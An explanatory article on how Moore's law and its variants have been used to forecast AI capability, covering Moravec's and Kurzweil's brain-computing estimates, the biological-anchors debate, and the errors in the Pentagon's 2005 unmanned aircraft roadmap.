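# Does computing power for AI follow Moore's law, and do sensors and software keep pace?

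## What Moore's law says, and what else is called by its name

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many of them wired together. Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965, when the most complex chip in his laboratory had about sixty components. By 2004 Intel was selling a processor with 592 million transistors.

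Around 2005 a number of roboticists and futurists, and the United States Department of Defense, extended this record into forecasts of intelligent machines. The reasoning has three parts:

1. The computing available for artificial intelligence (AI) doubles on a fixed schedule.
2. Sensors and software improve on the same kind of schedule.
3. One can therefore work out roughly when machines will see, decide and move about without a human operator.

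The third part also needs an estimate of how much computing a given ability takes, since a growth rate alone isn't enough to predict a date. But the first question is what doubles, and how often. Published answers differ by more than most people who cite the law seem to realise.

### One year, two years, eighteen months

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each component cheaper, because they share the price of the silicon and its package. Past a certain point, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The number of components per chip that minimizes this cost was about 50 in 1965. It had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, though he was less sure beyond that. He concluded that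 the number would reach 65,000 by 1975.

Moore had little evidence, only five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Tom Halfhill, in Microprocessor Report (2004), also complained that the arithmetic is wrong, because ten doublings of 50 give 51,200 rather than the 65,000 Moore predicted. But Moore's line starts from a single transistor in 1959, and sixteen doublings of one give 65,536.

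Ten years on, the forecast had come out well, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, took the growth apart to see where it had come from. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area since 1959. Finer lines had packed about 32 times as much into each unit of area. Multiplied together, those two account for a 640-fold increase, and the annual doubling required about 65,000-fold, which left a factor of roughly 100. Moore credited that remainder to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that designers had learned to squeeze out the wasted space between components. He thought there was little space left to squeeze, perhaps another factor of four. With cleverness nearly used up, only the other two sources would remain, and he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. (A 640-fold rise in sixteen years is a doubling every 21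 months, so two years was a rounded figure.)

Moore's estimate of the slower growth rate was about right, but the slowdown began five years earlier than he predicted. He had expected a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to keep the yearly doubling going until then. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recounts that radiation from the packaging material erased bits in these memories, and Intel dropped them after one product.

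The 18-month version, perhaps the most quoted, is not Moore's. "I never said 18 months," he told Gibbs in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview. In a conference speech, *Keynote Transcript* (2003), Moore attributed it to Dave House, an Intel colleague who had converted the transistor count into processor performance and decided that performance rose somewhat faster. Halfhill says instead that people averaged 12 and 24 months. Moore's account deserves more weight, since he worked with House and Halfhill names no one. In Moore's account, the 18 months also refers to processor performance rather than the number of transistors. Moore's own plot of Intel processors from 1971 onward shows performance doubling about every 20 months.

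Halfhill tested the three versions against the chips on sale in 2004, starting each curve from 50 transistors in 1965. Doubling every 12 months predicts 27.4 trillion transistors, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 24 months 37 million. Intel's Pentium M had 170 million and its largest Itanium 2 had 592 million. Halfhill judged the two-year curve "just about right". That is generous, because its prediction is too low by a factor of between 5 and 16, but it is much closer to the Pentium M than the other two. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, concluded that it had been "a number of different laws that have replaced each other in succession".

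### Six quantities that share the name

People have used the name "Moore's law" for many trends besides the one Moore described. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* traces how people extended a claim about manufacturing cost to processor performance, then to the economics of computing, then to social development. Microprocessor Report lists misuses of the name, including its application to disk capacity, network bandwidth, digital camera resolution and the fortunes of the software company Netscape. By 2006 Moore himself noted that people had attached his name to "nearly any exponential change in technology".

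Six quantities matter for forecasts about AI. They often rise together, but each can pull away from the others.

- Transistors per chip is what the law is about. The count leaves out how well designers use the transistors: Mollick points to Intel's 486 processor, which went from 20 to 41 million instructions per second (MIPS) between 1989 and 1991 with no change in transistor count.
- Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Heat limits it well before it limits the number of transistors, and by December 2004 Intel had already retreated from higher clock speeds in its Pentium 4 line while transistor counts kept rising.
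- Price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys after inflation, depends on the market as well as on the chip. Moore told Gibbs that memory prices had dropped 80 percent within a year because the industry had built too much capacity.
- Performance per watt improves mainly when designers can lower the voltage, and voltage has a floor, so this quantity can stall after the end of Dennard scaling (the rule that smaller transistors need proportionally less voltage and current, so that power per unit of chip area stays constant).
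- Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one AI model. A developer can raise it by buying more chips or running them for longer, even if the chips themselves do not improve.
- The world's total AI computing is the sum over all the AI chips in service, so it follows spending and factory output, and can soar while the largest single training run stands still.

The last item can be measured by counting all the chips installed so far or only the new ones, and by counting raw arithmetic or useful work. For the same set of chips, *AI chips*, a page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such trends, puts one-year growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold and growth in capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips, at 4.6-fold.

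Extending Moore's law to sensors and software is a larger leap. In his 1965 paper, Moore listed "automatic controls for automobiles" among the things that integrated circuits would bring, but he limited his forecast to digital electronics. He expected less radical change in linear circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as those from a radio receiver, because some of their parts have to store energy in a volume and so are hard to shrink. He did allow that integrated microwave sources might "completely revolutionize radar". His argument therefore gives some reason to expect better sensors where a sensor is mostly a chip, and much less where it depends on lenses, moving parts or the strength of a returning signal. It gives no reason either way for software, because a program has no cost per component that falls as the components get smaller.

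### Converting growth rates into doubling times

Some sources give growth per year and others give a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by *g* each year, its doubling time in years is

*T* = ln 2 / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 1.41 times a year gives 0.693 / 0.344, or about two years: 24 months. Growth of 5 times a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020, gives 0.693 / 1.609, or 0.43 years: 5.2 months. To go the other way, raise 2 to the power 12/*m*, where *m* is the doubling time in months.

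When a source gives both an annual growth rate and a doubling time, the conversion is worth checking because the two may not match. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and reported that density improved by 31 percent a year, "or a doubling around every 26 months". Compounded once a year, 31 percent growth doubles density every 31 months. The two figures nearly agree only if 31 percent is a continuously compounded rate, which is probably what the curve-fitting produced.

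When a quantity is the product of several others, their doublings add up. Moore's sixteen doublings up to 1975 break down into a little over four from chip area, five from finer lines and between six and seven from cleverness. The same arithmetic works for current data centres. The record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record electrical power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is 1.7 doublings a year for computing capacity and 1.2 for power. The difference, about half a doubling a year, must have come from better performance per watt, which would have doubled about every 23 months. The estimate is rough because it rests on a handful of record-holding sites. Still, it shows how total capacity can double every seven months while the hardware's performance per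 watt doubles about every two years, with larger power supplies making up most of the difference.

Small differences in doubling time make a large difference to a long forecast. The table shows the growth each doubling time implies over the 21 years from 2005 to 2026, and the year in which a forecast starting in 2005 would reach a thousandfold increase.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth from 2005 to 2026 | Thousandfold increase by |
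|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 times | about 1,400 times | 2025 |
| 18 months | 1.59 times | about 16,000 times | 2020 |
| 12 months | 2 times | about 2 million times | 2015 |

All three doubling times have circulated as "Moore's law". A writer who uses the shortest instead of the longest predicts over a thousand times more computing in 2026, and reaches a thousandfold increase ten years earlier. Errors about the starting point or the target matter less. If a forecaster underestimates the computing a task needs by a factor of ten, the predicted date is between six and seven years too early with a doubling every 24 months, and a little over three years too early with a doubling every 12 months. This makes such forecasts seem more reliable than they are. They tolerate large mistakes about how much computing a robot needs only if the growth rate is right, applies to the right quantity,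 and lasts.

### A trend that companies pay for

No physical principle requires transistor counts to double on any schedule. Moore told Gibbs that his forecast had come true partly because chip makers knew that a firm that fell behind the curve would lose out to its rivals, so they worked to keep up. Whether Moore's law lasts also depends partly on money. Intel was spending about $2.5 billion on research and development that year, by his estimate about a tenth of the industry's total, and single factories were costing over $2.5 billion. Work that engineers had once done fairly casually now took teams of people with doctorates.

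Manufacturers also used the curve as a timetable. Each generation of memory chips held four times as much as the last (one megabit, then four, sixteen and sixty-four), and Moore thought that Japanese manufacturers had become formidable once they could see what the next step would be. An industry association later wrote the schedule into a formal roadmap, with a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years. Companies then began releasing generations every two years to get ahead of their rivals, and the shrinking sped up. The pace changed in response to the roadmap, which would not happen with a law of nature. Money and rivalry are not sufficient for progress, though. Intel's charge-coupled memories, for example, did not work even though the company wanted them to.

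Progress in chips was also less regular than Moore's well-known 1975 graph suggests. The graph shows no chips between 1965 and 1968. Mollick found the explanation in a later paper by Moore, who had plotted only chips near the limit of what the industry could make and had trouble finding any from those years. That selection was reasonable for his purpose. But Robert Noyce, his co-founder at Intel, reprinted the graph in two widely read articles in 1977 without explaining how the chips had been selected, and readers took it for an unbroken record of chips in general. Mollick thinks, on circumstantial evidence, that much of the public belief in an exact law comes from those two articles.

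Moore was more sceptical of extrapolation than many of the people who used his name for it. "No physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever," he told the 2003 conference, though he expected another decade of progress on chips to be fairly straightforward. He liked to illustrate the point with examples. In 1975 he had remarked that silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, were growing about as fast as the chips were. A colleague later calculated that the trend implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000, but the large wafers of the following years measured about 12 inches. Moore had also plotted the semiconductor industry's revenue against world economic output, and the trends implied that the two would be equal in 2017.

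## Moravec's estimate of when computers would match the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that a computer would need 100 million MIPS to match the human brain. His estimate is the best known, and the Pentagon used it in its 2005 roadmap for unmanned aircraft. He took up the question out of frustration in the early 1970s, when he was a student of the AI pioneer John McCarthy and the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to run even his stereo vision program in real time.

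### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers know fairly well what it does, and they have written programs that do something similar. The calculation has four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image.
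2. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one comparable detection. Ten million detections at 100 instructions each come to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all nerve tissue computes as densely as the retina does, the brain is worth 100 million MIPS.

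That is 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec agreed that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at once without simulating any of them.

The inputs to Moravec's estimate are imprecise. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, put a detection at "a few hundred" instructions, which should raise the total several times over, but he kept it at almost 100 million MIPS. He also called the jump from retina to brain, the weakest step, "a risky extrapolation". Anders Sandberg, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), pointed out that the answer depends on how one measures size. By his count, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which lowers the estimate to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's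 figure might therefore be too small, but his own arithmetic makes it too large. He also made an estimate by counting the signals that pass between small columns of neurons in the cortex, and got 10 billion MIPS, at least a thousand times the estimate from neuron counts.

Moravec preferred volume to neuron count because evolution can produce one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so he expected it to maximize computing per unit of tissue rather than per cell. He admitted that the retina might do more or less computing per unit of volume than the rest of the brain.

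Moravec checked his estimate in two ways. The first used IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess. That is a thirtieth of his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But no independent evidence supports that efficiency, which is just the ratio of the two numbers he was comparing. The second check is somewhat better because it starts from different data. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, which would store 100 million megabytes at one byte each. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which again gives 100 million MIPS.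 Still, the byte per synapse is a guess, and the ratio of memory to speed reflects what suits computer buyers.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec's less known finding concerns the computers that AI researchers actually had. By his estimate general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. The reason lies in the prices that Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, lists. AI programs ran on $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. By 1990 a personal computer with 1 MIPS cost $1,000. In other words:

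computing per program = dollars per machine × computing per dollar

The first factor fell 10,000-fold in about 25 years, and the second, computing per dollar, rose by roughly as much. For power to stay level, computing per dollar must have doubled about every 23 months. Moravec gives similar rates for the period (every two years until 1980, then every 18 months), so his account is at least internally consistent.

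Spending per machine fell because military support for AI shrank after the Vietnam War, the number of research groups grew, and many researchers believed their machines were fast enough. Chess was the visible exception, because computer companies lent their best hardware for the publicity. A few AI laboratories received a parallel supercomputer, the Connection Machine CM-2, but Moravec never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of one with 4,096 processors, compared with 20 MIPS from his desktop workstation.

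After 1990 the price per machine stopped falling, and all the gain in computing per dollar went into making each machine more powerful. The computing power available to AI programs doubled ten times in ten years, reaching about 30 MIPS by 1994, 500 by 1998 and 1,000 by 2000.

A forecaster in 1965 who assumed that the computing used by AI programs would double every two years would have expected it to grow several thousandfold by 1990. Chips improved about that much, but the computing used by AI programs did not. Moore's law can help predict how much computing a dollar will buy, but the total also depends on how much people choose to spend, which can fall as well as rise.

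### How the date moved

Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) records how his estimates changed, and the table follows it except for two rows. The 1976 row comes from his essay of that year, and the last row comes from his Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots* (2008), which the magazine put online in 2009.

| Forecast made | Operations per second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
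| 1974 | 1 trillion | A national project costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| 1976 | About 1 trillion | $1 million | About 1986 |
| Late 1970s | About 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with funding like that of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 | 2020s |
| 2004 | 100 trillion | $1,000 | About 2030 |
| 2008 | 100 trillion | A home computer | About 2028 to 2038 |

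The first two rows disagree. In 2004 Moravec remembered asking for an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, but in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) he expected a million dollars to buy human equivalence within ten years. He assumed the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold in the first five years.

Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, which adds about 13 years to the forecast at a doubling every 24 months. The price he considered acceptable for the computer fell from billions of dollars to $1,000, a factor of more than a million, which adds over 40 years. So most of the delay came from his growing conviction that nobody would spend large sums on a computer for AI.

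Moravec's growth rate also needed revising. *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999), the earlier version of the magazine article, cited an Apple laptop with a little over 500 MIPS for $1,600. The 2008 text cites one with about 10,000 MIPS for $1,099. Computing per dollar therefore grew about 29-fold in eight or nine years, doubling every 20 to 22 months rather than the 12 months he had observed in the 1990s. Moravec did not call this a slowdown, but his forecast allowed for one, since closing a 10,000-fold gap in 20 to 30 years requires a doubling every 18 to 27 months.

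Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. In 2020, about $10,000 bought an Nvidia V100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), which is a chip that performs many simple calculations in parallel. It could do roughly 100 trillion operations a second, ten times what Moravec had predicted in the mid-1980s for that price and date. This comparison makes his forecast look slightly better than it was, because he was counting instructions on a general-purpose computer, not operations on a GPU.

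Moravec's predictions about robots were much less accurate. In 2000 he thought that 1,000 MIPS would let a robot find its way reliably through unfamiliar buildings, and that person-sized robots with 5,000 MIPS might do almost any simple chore by 2010. In 2008 he still expected the chore robot by 2010, but he had raised his estimates to 10,000 MIPS for reliable navigation and 20,000 for chores. Some desktop computers already had 50,000 MIPS, yet no such household robot was on sale in 2010. His estimates of how much computing power would be enough rose along with the amount available, which suggests that robots lacked more than computing power.

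### Kurzweil's version

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, brought the argument to a much larger public in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He expected supercomputers to reach that level by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020, and he expected machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029. He forecast the "Singularity", a transformation of human life by machine intelligence far beyond our own, for 2045.

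Kurzweil plotted the price-performance of computing across the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to chips, and argued that its growth was speeding up. By his account, the doubling time fell from three years around 1900 to two years in the middle of the century and one year by its end. Moravec had found the same acceleration in his own graph of 150 machines. A forecaster who accepts this claim will expect future growth to exceed even the fastest recent rate.

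The two Apple laptops suggest that Kurzweil's forecast for personal computers was too optimistic about the years after 2000. At the V100's price, 10¹⁶ operations a second cost about $1 million in 2020, a thousand times what the forecast implies. That gap equals ten years of progress at his one-year doubling time, or twenty at a two-year doubling time. Kurzweil did not assume that hardware was enough, though, and he devoted a chapter to how researchers would find the software.

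### What a factor of ten is worth

Later estimates of the brain's computing cover a far wider range, partly because they answer different questions. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in 2008 what it would take to emulate a brain, that is, to copy its workings in detail. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, reports their figures for three levels of detail: 10¹⁸ FLOP per second to model the firing of neurons, 10²² to model their electrical behaviour more closely, and 10²⁵ to include their chemistry. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. For these purposes a million FLOP per second is near enough to one MIPS.)

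In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The method he trusted most estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance, and it gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and less than 10 percent likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, because it is unclear how much computing a full reproduction of the retina needs and how closely the rest of the brain resembles it. Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ still falls within Carlsmith's preferred range.

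Each factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. The table shows how far each threshold shifts the date implied by Moravec's estimate, assuming a fixed budget.

| Threshold (operations per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith, low end) | 3 years earlier | 5 years earlier | 7 years earlier |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith, probably enough) | 3 years later | 5 years later | 7 years later |
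| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 7 years later | 10 years later | 13 years later |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith, high end) | 10 years later | 15 years later | 20 years later |
| 10¹⁸ (emulation, firing of neurons) | 13 years later | 20 years later | 27 years later |
| 10²² (emulation, electrical detail) | 27 years later | 40 years later | 53 years later |
| 10²⁵ (emulation, chemistry) | 37 years later | 55 years later | 73 years later |

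Within Carlsmith's range, the earliest and latest dates for computers matching the brain are 13 to 27 years apart, which is a tolerable uncertainty. Across the whole table, they are 40 to 80 years apart, which makes the forecast nearly uninformative.

The date also depends on the price threshold. Grace thought Moravec's $1,000 was far too low, because a machine that lasts three years and replaces a worker on $50 an hour is worth about $1 million. She estimated that computing was getting ten times cheaper every four years, so a threshold a thousand times higher brings the date forward by twelve years. She calculated that hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain would cost about $3 an hour to run at 2015 prices. She wrote that "we would already be in the robot revolution" if his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software.

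### Does hardware set the pace?

Moravec bases his case for hardware on a rough progression from thirty years of computer vision. A computer running at 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one at 10 MIPS could follow complex grey patches, and one at 100 MIPS could follow a road. Text and speech recognition also improved as computers became more powerful. In 1976 he had compared AI to flight, where early designers struggled because they lacked a strong enough engine, and refined the wings once they had something in the air.

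McCarthy thought the field lacked ideas. Moravec remembers him joking that human-level AI would take two Newtons and three Einsteins rather than bigger computers. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and he believed that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. But the paper is less one-sided than the joke, because he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

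McCarthy also proposed a test of whether speed was all that was missing. If it was, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human-quality vision in slow motion. On Moravec's own figures, the laboratory's computer could fully process a large image in about 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. He had already used several times that much computer time, but nobody could produce such a demonstration. The best answer to McCarthy is that researchers find out what works by trying things, and they can't try much at two days an image. Moravec argued along these lines in his 1976 essay, saying that faster machines would let people compare schemes by experiment that they could only theorize about. The claim that hardware limits how quickly researchers develop ideas is easier to defend than the claim that they already have the ideas.

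Robin Hanson, later known as an economist, questioned the same point in 1998. If progress depends on the computing power a typical researcher has, he asked, why not fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest? Moravec replied with a simple model in which the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a $100,000 workstation that starts at 100 MIPS, would each have 100 million MIPS in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million supercomputers would have enough power by year 14, but Moravec didn't expect them to succeed, because ten people could not get through enough trial and error. His reply concedes much of Hanson's point, since it makes progress depend on researchers as well as machines. Hanson noted that the model needed a rule for trading one against the other.

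Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples were selective. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because these fields seemed to need more computing power than was available. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and Moravec's ladder gave no evidence about those problems. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and vast stores of knowledge. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone suddenly gave a few researchers enormous computers, but maintained that computing was "the pacing factor" for the time being.

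Machine learning has since weakened Hanson's distinction but not removed it. Carlsmith points out that training turns computation, data and other resources into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. In an essay reposted on the blog New Savanna (2026), a vision researcher describes spending months at Oxford building assumptions about images into his systems by hand, until in early 2021 a simpler system with far more training compute beat them. He went back to Moravec's 1976 essay and was persuaded. This is only one person's account, but it concerns vision, the field from which Moravec drew his argument.

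### The dispute over biological anchors

Training a program can take far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. A computer fast enough to run a brain-like program may therefore be useless to someone who does not yet have the program. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at the funder Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the brain's computing power, known as "biological anchors", to estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system and when someone could afford it. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors*, her report gave a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

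The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he imagines a conversation with Moravec in 1988. He argues that the arrival date depends on how much computing is available, how fast knowledge of cognition and algorithms improves, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first, but the second is much harder to measure, and they know almost nothing about the third. The imagined Moravec protests that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift the date by only about seven years. The arithmetic is correct if computing power doubles every 12 months, but it assumes that a mind requires a fixed amount of computing, and Yudkowsky argues that this amount falls as people learn.

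Moravec was also confident that the computing power needed could fall below the brain's own level. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do everything in parallel. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. By his figures, the brain also uses about half a million times more energy for computing than physics requires. Neither argument establishes how much less computing power would be enough, so they don't give a date.

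Yudkowsky's dialogue is unfair to Moravec in one respect. In it, he predicts strong AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second. By his own account, Moravec forecast that much computing in a $10,000 machine for 2020 or 2030. But several supercomputers had already passed 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s, Moravec reported, including one that Virginia Tech had assembled from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. He noted that none of them was available for robotics, so his supporters can still say that nobody had tried. Nobody had a program that would have turned such a machine into a mind, either.

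Defenders of Cotra's report replied that it was meant to give a rough upper bound. If scaling up known methods would work and becomes affordable by some date, finding a better method can only make that date earlier. This is a fair reply to the complaint that nobody can foresee the methods, but it assumes that the known methods would work at the estimated scale. It also means that the median of the distribution, the 2052 that people quoted, is not a best guess.

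Expectations have since moved earlier. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra with being right about scaling and most of the assumptions her critics attacked, but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible and puts current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. By 2022, Cotra had already moved her own estimate earlier, to 2040. Opinion has shifted toward Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner than her report did, but this is weaker evidence for his view than AI's actual arrival would be.

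## The Pentagon's 2005 roadmap for unmanned aircraft

In August 2005 the Office of the United States Secretary of Defense published its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030*, which used Moravec's estimate to help decide which aircraft to build. The roadmap lists the missions that commanders wanted unmanned aircraft to fly and gives dates by which the technology should be ready. It was the third edition, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned aircraft capabilities expanding in war on terrorism*. A planning task force wrote it to guide defence research and purchases, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. By September 2004, some twenty types of unmanned aircraft had already flown over 100,000 hours in Afghanistan and Iraq.

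The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap* (2005), the third edition, took its method from the first, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001). The first edition plotted "Moore's Law-style trends" for engines, sensors, data links and information processing. It estimated the year in which each trend would reach the level a mission needed, then compared that year with the service lives of planned aircraft. The library abstract of the 2005 edition also uses the phrase "Moore's Law-style trends".

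An aircraft with no pilot aboard can fly itself, relying on onboard processors, as the high-altitude Global Hawk does, or take orders over a data link from a pilot on the ground, as the smaller Predator does. The task force expected commercial markets to drive advances in processors, and advised the department to concentrate its own research on radiation-tolerant circuits and algorithms. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* summed up the forecast as "near-sentient robots" that would carry cargo, bomb distant targets and fight other aircraft.

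### A computer to match the pilot

The task force reasoned that a machine replacing a pilot would need a pilot's thinking speed, memory and trained responses. It put human capacity at 100 million MIPS of speed and 100 million megabytes of memory, the same figures Moravec had reached. It described these figures as "generally agreed", although Sandberg had already reached very different figures for speed.

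The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected supercomputers, which were then within a factor of ten of the target, to reach it by about 2015, and expected a processor of that speed to cost about $10,000 by 2030. But the roadmap's section on aircraft control gives 2015 as the year when microprocessors match the brain, and attributes the prediction to Moore's law. A microprocessor is a single chip that usually costs far less than $10,000, so the two sections' dates differ by about fifteen years. The aircraft control section may have mistakenly applied the supercomputer date to microprocessors. The fastest graphics chips of 2015 performed about 7 trillion operations a second, well under a tenth of the target.

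The task force did not state a growth rate for the price forecast, but the forecast implies that computing power per dollar doubles roughly every 18 months. The newest supercomputer on the task force's chart, Cray's Red Storm, cost about $90 million. If that bought a tenth of human speed in 2005, human speed cost $900 million. A fall to $10,000 by 2030 is a 90,000-fold improvement, or about 16.5 doublings in 25 years. The forecast that supercomputers would reach human speed in 2015 doesn't fit this rate. A tenfold gain in ten years needs a doubling only every three years, and with a doubling every 18 months supercomputers would have reached human speed by 2010.

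The task force blamed slow processors for holding autonomy back. Its example was Pilot's Associate, a failed Air Force attempt in the 1980s to build a robotic helper for fighter pilots. However, its own history of the field also includes Condor, an experimental aircraft built for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Condor flew by itself from take-off to landing in 1988, when 1 MIPS still cost over $1,000. Flying a planned route takes very little computing. A fighter pilot mostly has to deal with events that weren't planned, and neither example shows how many MIPS that takes.

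The 2005 roadmap is also wrong about the limits of chip manufacturing. It gives 0.1 micron (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre) as the smallest feature that ultraviolet manufacturing could produce, and expects silicon to reach its limits between 2015 and 2020. Intel had already been selling processors made with a 0.09-micron process since February 2004. The error goes back to the first edition, which claimed that electrons would tunnel through anything smaller because 0.1 micron is only "a few atoms" across. It is about 400 silicon atoms across. Moore's law also implied that chips would pass 0.1 micron well before 2015. Chips on sale in 2000 had 0.18-micron features, and doubling the density every two years shrinks each feature by about 30 percent, which leads to 0.09 micron in 2004.

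The mistake affected the rest of the forecast, because the planners expected unmanned aircraft to mature just as other kinds of processors replaced silicon. The first edition listed optical processors as commercially available between 2000 and 2005, biochemical ones between 2005 and 2015, and molecular ones between 2015 and 2025. None had replaced silicon by 2026.

### Why MIPS and FLOP give different answers

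Whether the processor forecasts came true depends on the unit. The task force plotted supercomputers in MIPS, but supercomputer makers and users measure speed in FLOP per second. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, the 2015 forecast was out of date before publication, because in June 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L topped the supercomputer rankings with 137 trillion FLOP per second, or 137 million MIPS.

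Instructions and FLOP measure different work. An instruction is any single step of a program, such as fetching a number, comparing two numbers or jumping to another part of the code. A program that searches a database may execute billions of instructions without one FLOP, while a single instruction on a modern chip can start dozens or hundreds of FLOP by applying the same arithmetic to a whole block of numbers. A chip's FLOP rate also depends on how many bits each number has. The V100, which cost $10,000 in 2020, performs about 7 trillion FLOP per second on 64-bit numbers, a fourteenth of the roadmap's target, and about 112 trillion on 16-bit numbers, which exceeds the target.

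A third estimate uses general-purpose processors. A large server chip from 2024, such as AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965, runs at roughly 3 billion cycles a second and has a list price of nearly $15,000. If each core completes three instructions per cycle, the chip reaches about 1.7 million MIPS, or about a sixtieth of the 100 million MIPS target. On this estimate, $10,000 is unlikely to buy the target amount by 2030.

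So the price forecast either came true ten years early or will probably fail, depending on what one wants to run. Neural networks consist almost entirely of low-precision arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, so the generous count is fairer for them. But the task force had a general-purpose computer in mind and could not have known that neural networks would become dominant.

Memory has done worse. A hundred million megabytes is 100 terabytes, thousands of times the 16 or 32 gigabytes of working memory in an ordinary personal computer in 2026. One large solid-state drive can store that much, but it is far slower than working memory, which is what Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS described.

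### Sensors, engines and software

An autonomous aircraft needs processors, sensors and software, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense fitted a curve only for processors. For sensors, it drew charts of stages of development. Cameras progress from one broad band of light to several bands and then to hundreds, and radar progresses from detecting moving vehicles to tracking them and then identifying them. The stages have rough dates, but neither the charts nor the long appendix on sensors gives a quantity that doubles. The appendix mentions Moore's law only in reference to the computers that process the radar signal.

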